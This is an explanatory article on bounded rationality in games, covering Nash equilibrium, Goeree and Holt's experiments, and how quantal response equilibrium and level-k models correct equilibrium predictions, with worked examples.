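# Bounded rationality in games: how quantal response and level-k models correct Nash equilibrium predictions

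## Nash equilibrium and the games in which people depart from it

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where a person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Examples include price wars, auctions and penalty kicks. The field's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Economists use the concept about as routinely as supply and demand.

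When experimenters pay people to play games, the choices they record often differ from the Nash equilibrium, sometimes widely and in a consistent direction. Two families of models are meant to correct the equilibrium predictions while keeping much of the Nash framework. Quantal response models allow for mistakes, and assume that people make a mistake less often the more it reduces their expected payoff. Level-k models assume that people reason only a limited number of steps about each other.

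### What the equilibrium assumes

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff matrix can show all of this when there are two players and a few actions. The matrix below comes from the experiments in Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right at the same time. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in US cents.

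| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

This is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Row prefers Top-Left and Bottom-Right, Column prefers the other two cells, and one of Row's preferred cells is worth far more to Row than the other.

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Row thinks Column will go Left one time in four. Top then has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 320 + 0.75 × 40 = 110 cents, and Bottom has 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70 cents. Top is therefore Row's best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.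 Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

Nash equilibrium assumes that players always choose their best option given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about each other's play are correct. Its predictions depend mostly on the second assumption. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in games, point out that in ordinary matching pennies best response alone rules out nothing. Row can play Heads if she expects Column to play Heads. Column would play Heads if he expected Row to play Tails, Row would play Tails if she expected Column to play Tails, and Column would play Tails if he expected Row to play Heads. Every choice is a best response to some belief, so the game has a definite prediction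 only if beliefs must also be correct.

Bounded rationality, an idea the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s, holds that people decide with limited information, time and computing power, and so often settle for a choice that is good enough. These limits make Nash equilibrium's two assumptions, exact best response and correct beliefs, less realistic in different ways. Finding an exact best response takes arithmetic, and people can make mistakes, most easily when the options are close in value. Forming correct beliefs is circular, because to predict Column, Row has to work out what Column expects of Row, which depends on what Column thinks Row expects of Column. In equilibrium, these expectations are consistent with each other. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash, thought that people avoid such circular definitions when they reason strategically,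 and instead work step by step until they reach an answer. Crawford and colleagues interpret the experimental evidence the same way.

There is some direct evidence that people find complex games harder. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-by-two games and used the payoffs to build an index of each game's complexity. People took longer over games that scored higher, and in a follow-up with 500 new games they were also less sure that they had chosen well. These correlations are modest, 0.21 to 0.24. Choices were also noisier in the more complex games, where the same gap in expected payoff affected them less.

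### Solving the lopsided matching pennies game

This game has no equilibrium in which both players choose with certainty. If Column plays Left, Row prefers Top; if Row plays Top, Column prefers Right; if Column plays Right, Row prefers Bottom; and if Row plays Bottom, Column prefers Left. The equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and players will mix only if both of their options have the same expected payoff, because otherwise they would take the better one.

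Let Row play Top with probability p. Column's expected payoffs are

- Left: 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p
- Right: 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p

These are equal when p = 0.50. Now let Column play Left with probability q. Row's expected payoffs are

- Top: 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 280q
- Bottom: 40q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 40q

Row's two choices have equal expected payoffs when 320q = 40, where q is the probability that Column plays Left, so q = 0.125. In the unique Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left with this probability and Row plays Top half the time. Row earns 75 cents on average and Column earns 60.

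Row's equilibrium probability depends only on Column's payoffs, so Row's 320-cent payoff in Top-Left does not affect it. If that payoff is x, the same algebra gives q = 40/x, while p stays at 0.50 whatever x is. If x rose to 3,200 cents, Row would still play Top half the time, and Column would play Left just over one time in a hundred. This is because if Row favoured Top, Column would always play Right and Row would never get the large payoff. Someone seeing the matrix for the first time seems unlikely to choose this way, though, and Goeree and Holt's subjects did not. The experimenters ran three versions of the game that differed only in x, with 25 people in each role.

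| Row's payoff in Top-Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players responded to their own payoffs. In this own-payoff effect, people choose an action more often when its payoff rises, even where the mixed Nash equilibrium implies that their behaviour should not change. Risk aversion cannot explain the departure from the 50% prediction, because Column only ever receives 40 or 80, and with two possible payoffs Column's attitude to risk does not affect the calculation. The even split in the symmetric version is weak evidence for the equilibrium, since people with no idea what to do would also split evenly. Goeree and Holt conclude that the mixed equilibrium seems to work there "only by coincidence".

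Column players chose Left 16% of the time, which is close to the Nash prediction but not a best response to what Row players did. Row players chose Top 96% of the time, so Left was worth 41.6 cents to Column and Right 78.4. All 25 Column players should have chosen Right, but four chose Left. Those four made Top the better choice for Row, although playing it 96% of the time is far from the Nash prediction. With 16% of Column players on Left, Top was worth 84.8 cents to Row and Bottom 73.6. If all of them had chosen Right, Top would have been worth 40 cents and Bottom 80.

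### Ten pairs of games

The matching pennies games come from a larger study in which Goeree and Holt ran ten games in two versions each. The games covered the textbook categories (simultaneous and sequential moves, with and without private information). In the "treasure" version, behaviour was close to the Nash prediction. In the "contradiction" version, they changed a payoff in a way that left the equilibrium the same, or at least should not matter under the usual theory, and behaviour changed a lot. In a few pairs, the prediction instead changed a lot and behaviour changed little.

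The subjects were economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, in cohorts of ten, who earned an average of about $35 in a two-hour session. They first played another two-person game for ten rounds with changing partners, so they were used to the laboratory and to thinking about an opponent. They then played a series of different games, each only once. The experimenters alternated whether the treasure or the contradiction came first and always put other games between the two.

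Playing a game only once avoids a problem with repeated play. When two RAND mathematicians had a pair of players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, Nash objected that this was really one long game with many moves, in which cooperation could make sense. But a single round also removes any chance to learn, so a sceptic can attribute the anomalies to confusion. The treasures are evidence against that explanation, because the same people, under the same rules, behaved much as Nash equilibrium implies until a payoff changed. Goeree and Holt chose the pairs of games for this contrast, so their results can't show how often Nash equilibrium fails in games generally.

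In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers have lost identical antiques, and the airline asks each for a separate claim between 180 and 300. It pays both travellers the lower claim, but adds a reward R for whoever claimed less and subtracts a penalty R from whoever claimed more. If R is above 1, a claim of 300 is never a best response, since 299 pays more against both 300 and 299. Once both travellers see that nobody will claim 300, the same reasoning rules out 299, then 298, and so on down to 180, which is the only Nash equilibrium. This argument requires only that both travellers are rational, know this of each other, and can follow the reasoning through 120 steps, without a separate assumption that their beliefs are correct. It also holds for the claims from 2 to 100 that Kaushik Basu used when he invented the game in 1994, as *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) recounts.

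Fifty people played the game with R = 180 and again with R = 5. With the high penalty, close to 80% chose the equilibrium claim of 180, and the average claim was 201. With the low penalty, about the same share chose the highest claim, 300, and the average was 280. The equilibrium is the same in both versions, but a mistake loses much more money when the penalty is high. Someone who claims 300 against a partner who claims 180 loses 180 cents when R is 180 and 5 cents when R is 5. If the partner also claims 300, undercutting by one cent gains only 4 cents in the low-penalty game.

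Another of the ten comes from the game theorist David Kreps, who suggested that many players would choose an action that is not part of any equilibrium.

| | Left | Middle | Non-Nash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

The game has an equilibrium at Top-Left, another at Bottom-Right, and a mixed one in which Column uses Left and Middle. None of them includes the Column action that the experimenters labelled Non-Nash. Yet 68% of Column players chose it. Non-Nash pays Column a safe 30 cents, while the other actions pay at most 20 cents more and risk a loss of $1 or $2.50. Fear of losing money was not the reason for the choice, because the share was still 64% after Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff, which removed every possible loss.

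Non-Nash was also the right choice for Column players. Since 68% of Rows chose Top, it was worth 30 cents to Column, compared with about −1 for Middle, −46 for Left and −157 for Right. Top was worth more than twice as much to Row as Bottom, but 32% of Rows chose Bottom. As in matching pennies, errors by a minority changed the best response for everyone else.

### The guessing game

In the traveller's dilemma, players face both a long chain of reasoning and the temptation of a high claim. The guessing game that the economist Nagel made famous in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) lacks that temptation, so it is closer to a pure test of how far people follow a chain of reasoning. Everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Tied winners split the prize.

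The average cannot be above 100, so the target, two-thirds of the average, cannot be above 66.7. No guess above 66.7 can do better than 66.7 itself, so a player can rule those guesses out. If everyone does the same, the average is at most 66.7 and the target at most 44.4, which rules out every guess above 44.4. The next ceilings are 29.6, 19.8 and 13.2. After k rounds the ceiling is 100 × (2/3)^k, which falls below 1 in the twelfth round and approaches 0 as the rounds continue. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

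Each step of the reasoning is easy, but the equilibrium requires all of them. It also requires confidence that everyone else has taken them, since 0 is a poor guess when the average is 35. First-time players rarely choose 0.

### How to score a prediction

The gap between 50% and 96% is plain to see, but comparing several models over many games takes a common score. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, a comparison of the main models on ten sets of experimental data, use the likelihood. A model gives a probability to every action. The likelihood is the probability it gave to the choices people actually made, all multiplied together:

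$$L = \Pr(a_1) \times \Pr(a_2) \times \dots \times \Pr(a_n)$$

Higher scores are better. Counting how often players chose the action the model rated most likely would be simpler, but it would treat forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same.

In the lopsided matching pennies game, 24 Row players chose Top and one chose Bottom. Nash equilibrium predicts Top with probability 0.50, so the likelihood of these choices is 0.5^25, about 3 in 100 million, the same as under 50-50 guessing. A prediction of 96% Top would make them about 500,000 times as likely. Nash does better for Column, where four players chose Left and 21 chose Right. The Nash likelihood of those choices, 0.125^4 × 0.875^21, is about 500 times the likelihood under 50-50 guessing.

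That last forecast is read off the data, so it fits perfectly but doesn't help predict any other game. To measure out-of-sample prediction, a researcher fits a model on some games and scores it on others. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the accidents of one data set and then do badly on the next, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Wright and Leyton-Brown split their data by whole games, so they never score a model on a game used to set its parameters.

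It also matters whether one is predicting initial or practised play. Initial play is how people choose in a game they have not played before and get no feedback on, while practised play comes after many rounds with results. Crawford and colleagues distinguish two reasons for expecting equilibrium. People may learn to play it through plenty of experience with closely similar games, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Or they may work it out on first sight, which is far less plausible when the reasoning is complicated. The data in this section are of initial play, so only the second reason applies.

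Likelihood is a product of probabilities, so it is zero if even one person takes an action that the model gave probability zero, however well the model predicted everyone else. This often happens with Nash equilibrium: in 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, every equilibrium excluded an action that somebody chose. A likelihood of zero therefore doesn't show whether a prediction was mostly right or mostly wrong. In the traveller's dilemma, the prediction that everyone claims 180 was right for nearly 80% of people when the penalty was high and wrong for most people when it was low, but its likelihood is zero in both cases.

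The usual repair is to assume that players pick an action at random with some small probability, and to estimate that probability from the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown do this, and *General Social Agents* (2025), which tests AI agents as predictors of human play against equilibrium models, smooths its equilibrium predictions for the same reason. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) object that this adds a parameter that matters, so the repaired model is no longer the original one. They recommend changing the score instead, to the squared error, which is the squared gap between predicted and observed frequency, summed over actions. In one of their examples, 100 people choose among three actions with frequencies of 1%, 19% and 80%. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 80% is almost perfect and one of 0%, 100% and 0% is hopeless, but both have a likelihood of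 zero. Their squared errors are 0.0002 and about 1.3.

Likelihood is still the more common choice, and researchers who use it include some allowance for error. Purely random error is a crude allowance because it makes a mistake that loses a fortune as likely as one that loses a cent. But in the traveller's dilemma, people departed from 180 far more often when doing so cost 5 cents than when it cost 180 cents.

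## Quantal response equilibrium, with correct beliefs and noisy choices

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a QRE, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but they sometimes make mistakes. They also correctly anticipate how often everyone else will choose each option. QRE therefore keeps Nash equilibrium's assumption of correct beliefs but drops its assumption of exact best response.

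The case for quantal response equilibrium draws on psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They seldom erred when the difference was large, but their answers approached chance as it shrank to nothing. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) applies this pattern to economic choice, with expected payoffs in place of brightness. If people misjudge payoffs when they choose alone, they presumably do so in games as well. Other players then have a reason to allow for these errors, because the best response to an opponent who never errs can be a poor response to one who does, as in the Kreps game.

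An older way to allow for error is to compute the Nash equilibrium and then add noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, object that this ignores how one player's noise affects the other's payoffs. In the lopsided matching pennies game, adding noise afterwards would leave Row playing Top 50% of the time whatever the error rate, since Nash equilibrium and purely random choice both imply an even split. In a QRE, each player's errors change the expected payoffs of the other's options, so the prediction can be far from the Nash equilibrium. The model needs only one extra parameter and does not assume that people are altruistic, spiteful or biased in any particular direction.

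### How payoffs become choice probabilities

Suppose a player can choose A or B, with expected payoffs π_A and π_B. The player does not act on these payoffs exactly, but on perceived payoffs, which include a random disturbance:

$$\pi_A + \frac{\varepsilon_A}{\lambda} \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_B + \frac{\varepsilon_B}{\lambda}$$

The player picks the action with the higher perceived payoff, which is A if the difference in disturbances, ε_B − ε_A, is smaller than λ(π_A − π_B). When λ, the logit precision, is large, the disturbances hardly affect the choice, and when it is small, they largely determine it.

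McKelvey and Palfrey's model is usually applied with disturbances that are independent and come from the same distribution for every option. Neither disturbance is then more likely to be the larger one, so the player chooses A half the time when the payoffs are equal and more than half the time when A is better. The exact curve depends on the distribution. Normally distributed disturbances give the probit model, which statisticians also use for individual choices. The extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with one long tail, gives the logit formula:

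$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{\lambda \pi_A}}{e^{\lambda \pi_A} + e^{\lambda \pi_B}}$$

With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. The odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power λ(π_A − π_B), so they depend only on the difference in payoffs. If λ is 0.03 and payoffs are in cents, a player choosing between two options picks the better one 57% of the time when it pays 10 cents more, 82% when it pays 50 cents more, and 95% when it pays a dollar more.

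Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change the prediction. This agrees with the Kreps game, where an extra 300 cents on every payoff barely changed how many people chose the safe action. Multiplying every payoff does change the prediction, because doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. A value of λ therefore has no meaning without its unit. The same behaviour gives a λ one hundred times larger when the payoffs are in dollars instead of cents.

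### The equilibrium

The logit formula turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other player's choice probabilities. A QRE is a fixed point of this process. If players calculate their expected payoffs from the QRE probabilities and then choose by the logit rule, they choose with those same probabilities.

For the lopsided matching pennies game, let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Top is worth 320q − 40 cents more to Row than Bottom, and Left is worth 40 − 80p cents more to Column than Right. A logit QRE is a pair (p, q) that solves both of these equations:

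$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(320q - 40)}} \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(40 - 80p)}}$$

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one QRE. Under quantal response, a small change in beliefs causes only a small change in choices, so the map from the players' choice probabilities to their quantal responses is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged, and that set is a QRE. The matching pennies game has exactly one. Row plays Top more often the more Column plays Left, and Column plays Left less often the more Row plays Top, so one response curve rises, the other falls, and they can cross only once.

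The same equilibrium can also describe players who make no mistakes. If the disturbances are real parts of each player's payoff, known only to that player, then each player picks the best option, and the choices look random only to people who can't see the disturbances. In 1973, John Harsanyi used private disturbances like these to explain why people might appear to play mixed strategies. He studied what happens as the disturbances vanish, whereas in a QRE they stay.

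At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and everyone chooses at random. As λ grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. If an option remains worse than another by at least d > 0, its odds against the better option are at most e^(−λd), which goes to zero. In the limit, players therefore choose only best responses, and because their beliefs are correct, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

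QRE can also be used to select among a game's Nash equilibria. Play is random at λ = 0, and one can follow the QRE continuously from there as λ rises. McKelvey and Palfrey called this path the principal branch and showed that in almost all games it leads to a single Nash equilibrium. Take a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and anyone can earn a safe amount a by catching a hare. For a between 0 and 4, both hunting the stag is an equilibrium and so is both catching hares. The branch selects the equilibrium in which both hunters take the action that earns more on average against a partner who chooses at random. Hunting the stag earns 2 on average against such a partner. If a is below 2, both hunters therefore favour the stag as soon as λ rises above 0, which makes the stag more attractive still, and the branch ends with both hunting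 it. If a is above 2, it ends with both catching hares.

Harris, McCallum and Harre show in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that some games, including some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, have several logit equilibria at the same λ even though they have only one Nash equilibrium.

### Solving the lopsided matching pennies game

The two equations have no simple algebraic solution, but a computer or calculator can solve them numerically for any λ. The last two columns show what each player gains, in cents, by choosing the better option.

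| λ | Top | Left | Gain from Top over Bottom | Gain from Right over Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 105 | 19 |
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 57 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 4 |
| ∞ (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

When both players choose at random, Row expects to earn much more from Top, while Column is indifferent. As λ rises from zero, Row therefore moves first, shifting quickly toward Top. Column has an incentive to switch to Right only once Row favours Top, and that incentive never exceeds about 28 cents, so Column moves slowly. As Column moves to Right, Top loses its advantage. Row's odds of choosing Top depend on λ multiplied by this advantage. Up to about λ = 0.03, λ grows faster than the advantage shrinks, and the probability of Top climbs to 0.847. After that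 the advantage shrinks faster, and the probability falls back to 0.50.

This is the own-payoff effect that Nash equilibrium rules out. If the 320 in Top-Left were 80, the game would be symmetric and the QRE would be an even split at every λ. With 320, Row plays Top more than half the time at every positive, finite λ.

Goeree and Holt's subjects played Top 96% of the time and Left 16% of the time. The λ that makes these choices most likely is about 0.043, at which the QRE is 83% Top and 24% Left. With this one fitted parameter, the data are almost 50,000 times as likely under the QRE as under the Nash equilibrium. But Row players chose Top more often than the QRE predicts at any λ, since its maximum is 85%. With only 25 Row players, the difference could be due to chance, because if each chose Top with probability 0.847, at least 24 would do so in about one sample in eleven. Chance is a less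 plausible explanation in the version of the game where Top-Left paid Row 44 cents. There the QRE never puts Top below about 35%, yet only two of 25 people chose it, and a count that low would happen about one time in 400.

The model uses a single λ for both players, but their choices imply very different values. Given what Column players actually did, Top was worth only 11 cents more than Bottom, so λ would have to be about 0.28 for 96% of Row players to pick it. Column players had 37 cents to gain from Right, and 84% took it, which implies a λ of about 0.045. The experimenters had no reason to expect people in one role to be six times as precise as people in the other. Risk aversion does not help, because it makes 320 cents worth less relative to 80 and so lowers the peak rate at which the model predicts Row will play Top. Row players behaved as if Column was much more likely to play Left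 than Column really was, which a model with correct beliefs does not allow.

### How small errors build up in the traveller's dilemma

Noise moves one player's choices from 50% to about 85% in matching pennies, and in the traveller's dilemma it can move the prediction from one end of the range of claims to the other. Claims run from 180 to 300. Both travellers receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant also gains R while the higher claimant loses R.

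Consider a traveller who is thinking of raising a claim by one cent, from c to c + 1. The change in expected payoff is

$$\Pr(\text{partner claims } c+1 \text{ or more}) - R \times \Pr(\text{partner claims } c \text{ or } c+1)$$

A traveller who raises a claim by one cent gains a cent whenever the partner claims more, and loses R only if the partner's claim is right next to the traveller's own. If the partner's claims are spread over many values, any particular value is rare, so a small R does little to deter the traveller from claiming more. Against a partner who picks any of the 121 possible claims with equal probability, the best claim is 300 − 2R, which is 290 when R is 5. When R is 180, the formula gives a number below the minimum claim, so the best claim is the minimum, 180.

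The spread in claims comes from errors. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999) ran a repeated version of the game and estimated the precision λ at about 0.12, with payoffs in cents. Suppose R is 5 and a traveller with this precision is certain that the partner will claim 180. Every higher claim earns 5 cents less than 180 would, so each is about 55% as likely to be chosen. Because there are 120 higher claims, together they get nearly all of the probability, and 180 gets only 1.5%. The traveller's average claim is about 240.

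A partner who expects these noisy claims does better by claiming high, which makes high claims better still for the traveller. The process settles at an equilibrium with an average claim of about 283, close to the average of 280 in Goeree and Holt's low-penalty game. With R at 180, a higher claim against a partner at 180 loses 180 cents, which makes it less than one two-billionth as likely as a claim of 180. Claims therefore don't spread upward, and the QRE is almost exactly the Nash equilibrium.

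With the same λ, the model explains why behaviour is close to Nash under the high penalty and at the opposite end of the range under the low one, but it fits the details less well. In the low-penalty game, close to 80% of people claimed exactly 300, whereas the QRE spreads claims over the top of the range and puts only about 3% on 300. In the high-penalty game, about a fifth of people did not claim 180, whereas the QRE predicts that almost everyone would. Capra and colleagues' own experiments show the same broad pattern over repeated play. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a guide for running the game in classrooms, reports that decisions in those experiments were far from Nash when R was low and converged to it when R was high.

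The same feedback occurs when two firms compete on price. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's (2018) primer on QRE, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describes a 2002 experiment in which two sellers each named a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, while the more expensive seller had to match the lower price and sold a fraction of a unit. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash equilibrium is 60 whatever the fraction. When the more expensive seller sold 0.2 of a unit, the average price was just under 70. When it sold 0.8, being undercut hardly mattered, and the average was 121. With the λ of 0.12 from the traveller's dilemma, QRE predicts 78 and 128. Both predictions are somewhat high, but the model correctly predicts which treatment departs further from Nash. Noise that merely scattered prices around the Nash equilibrium, or pulled them towards the midpoint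 of the price range, could not have produced an average of 121, which is above that midpoint.

### Fits to earlier experiments

McKelvey and Palfrey tested their model by fitting it to experiments that others had run for different purposes. In one of these, Ochs (1995) had people play matching pennies games that differed only in Row's payoff for one cell. Sixteen people played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, in fixed roles but with changing partners. In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted, Row's payoff in Top-Left is four times that in Bottom-Right, and in the Nash equilibrium Row plays Top 50% of the time and Column plays Left 20%. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated the fits and obtained the same values of λ. Payoffs here are in 1982 US cents.

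| Rounds | Top, observed | Top, QRE | Left, observed | Left, QRE | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | ∞ |

For the first 48 rounds, QRE is much closer to Column's choices than the Nash prediction of 20% Left, and the fit for rounds 33 to 48 is nearly perfect. The infinite λ in the last row means only that the model did not fit, not that people finally learned to play Nash. Row played Top less than half the time in those four rounds, which a QRE can't produce in this game. The closest it can get is 50%, at λ = 0 or λ = ∞, so the fitting procedure moved to one end of the range. The estimate is λ = ∞ because Column's 28.5% Left is closer to the Nash 20% than to the 50% predicted at λ = 0.

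McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted two games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They estimated λ at about 1.3 for the game with four actions per player and 0.25 for the game with five. Even with payoffs in the same units, the estimates across these experiments range from 0.25 to 3.3, excluding the infinite one.

The larger weakness is that the model gets the size of the own-payoff effect wrong. When Goeree and colleagues fitted a single noise level to all three of Ochs's games, the model predicted a stronger pull towards Row's high payoff than people showed. In the one-shot game, by contrast, the pull was stronger than the model allows. They attribute the weaker pull in Ochs's games to risk aversion, since a risk-averse person values a large prize less than in proportion to its size. Ochs had tried to rule this out by paying in lottery tickets, which in theory makes people indifferent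 to risk, but Goeree and colleagues doubt that the method works.

They designed a new game to check. Each player had a safe option that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If players are risk-neutral, Column chooses the risky option at least half the time in every QRE, for any λ and any independent, identically distributed disturbances. In six groups of 10 to 12 people, Column players chose it only 35% of the time, and every group chose the safe option more often. Adding a single risk-aversion parameter repaired the fit. The estimates were 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.44 for the new game and 0.43 for a third set of experiments. A separate task, in which the same people chose between lotteries with no opponent, gave 0.31. The close agreement across games is evidence that risk aversion is more than an ad hoc fix. However, the model now needs a second parameter, and its original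 form fails in a game built to test it.

### Estimating λ and computing the equilibrium

Researchers can't observe λ, so they estimate it from people's choices by maximum likelihood. They solve for the QRE at each candidate λ and keep the λ that makes the observed choices most likely. Every action has a positive probability in a QRE, so one odd choice cannot reduce the likelihood to zero, as it can when a Nash equilibrium gives that action zero probability.

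The hard part is solving for the equilibrium. One method is to guess some probabilities, compute the logit responses, use those as the next guess, and repeat until nothing changes. This often works when λ is small, but in the lopsided matching pennies game at λ = 0.5 it cycles. If Row almost always plays Top, Column's response is almost always Right, Row's response to that is almost always Bottom, Column's is Left, and Row returns to Top. Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* describes a reliable alternative, which follows the principal branch from λ = 0, where the equilibrium is known because everyone chooses at random. The program estimates the direction in which the equilibrium moves as λ changes, takes a small step that way, corrects the result until it satisfies the equations, and repeats. In games with several branches, this finds only the one that starts from random play.

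At each step, the program must work out how every action's payoff depends on every other action, which becomes slow in large games. In 2016, Turocy put the practical limit at around 100 actions in total. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut in 2005 that avoids solving for the equilibrium. Players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so the observed frequencies of actions are a good estimate of what players expected each other to do. The researcher uses those frequencies to compute each action's expected payoff, then finds the λ that best explains the observed choices given those payoffs.

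Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, warn that the shortcut treats the game as a set of separate individual decisions and can give very different answers from the full method. For Ochs's last four rounds, an extreme case, the full method estimates an infinite λ, meaning perfectly precise choices, while the shortcut estimates a λ of zero, meaning purely random ones.

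Even the full method needs a lot of data. Turocy simulated 100 samples, each with 50 plays of Ochs's game by players whose true λ was 1.5. The full method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. The shortcut's estimates averaged 1.35 and were lower than the full method's in 86 of the 100 samples. Differences in estimated λ between small experiments may therefore mean very little.

### What the noise could be

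The logit formula does not depend on what causes the disturbances, and supporters of QRE have offered several explanations. The one closest to the experiments with lights and sounds is that people misperceive payoffs or make errors in calculating them, so the same person could choose differently when facing the same game twice.

The disturbances may also be tastes the researcher has left out, such as envy, altruism or a liking for one of the labels, in which case the person isn't making a mistake. Goeree and colleagues' work on risk aversion shows how part of the noise can turn out to be a preference once someone measures it. This reading makes it harder to assume that disturbances are independent and have the same distribution for every action, because a generous person's disturbance will systematically favour the generous action. The assumption matters because, without restrictions of this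 kind, QRE can match any behaviour in any game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Noise may also arise because people have had different experiences and so hold different beliefs. In repeated games, some may try an option that looks worse in order to learn about it, which is the rationale in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*.

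A different account explains the noise as a sensible response to the cost of thinking. Imagine a player who chooses the probabilities p_j of the available actions to maximise

$$\sum_j p_j \pi_j \; - \; \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice, which measures how random it is. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The probabilities that maximise the whole expression are the logit probabilities. Bland and Turocy describe λ as setting the rate at which a player trades randomness against payoff, and note that one can derive logit choice by supposing that people enjoy randomising.

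Models of control costs use the same mathematics with a more natural interpretation, in which choosing at random takes no effort and choosing precisely does. A higher λ means that precision takes less effort. With two options and a λ of 0.03, the effort of choosing one of them with certainty is equivalent to losing 23 cents. A player will make that much effort only if the better option is worth far more than the other, and otherwise settles for choosing it more often than not.

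Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) derived a version of the logit formula from the theory of rational inattention, in which people don't know what their options are worth and learning takes effort in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty. Unlike ordinary logit, their formula gives extra weight to options that looked good before the person gathered any information, and it reduces to the standard one only if all options looked alike beforehand. In a game, an action with a striking payoff such as 320 might look good before a player has thought about the opponent, and ordinary QRE has no term for this.

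A single round of choices can't separate these accounts, since all of them can produce the same probabilities, but they differ in what should change the noise. Zhu and colleagues found that the noise grows with the difficulty of the game. We would expect this if thinking takes effort or if people miscalculate, but there would be no obvious reason for it if the noise came only from stable tastes. The result suggests that λ depends on the problem as well as the person.

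## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, with exact choices and limited reasoning

In the lopsided matching pennies game, Row players chose as if they overestimated how often Column would play Left, a mistake that quantal response equilibrium rules out. Level-k models keep Nash equilibrium's assumption that players best respond exactly to their beliefs, but players form those beliefs in a few steps of reasoning and may be wrong. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed models of this kind in 1994 and 1995, and Nagel did so in her 1995 paper on the guessing game.

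The case for these models starts with people who are new to a game and have no record of how others play. To reach a Nash equilibrium, they would have to reason their way to a fixed point where everyone's beliefs and choices agree. Crawford (2008), in *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, argues that if this reasoning is demanding, QRE reasoning is even more so, because its fixed point consists of probabilities for every action. A simpler approach is to guess roughly what others will do on instinct, choose the best reply, and perhaps consider that others have thought of that reply too. On this view, most people stop after one to three steps.

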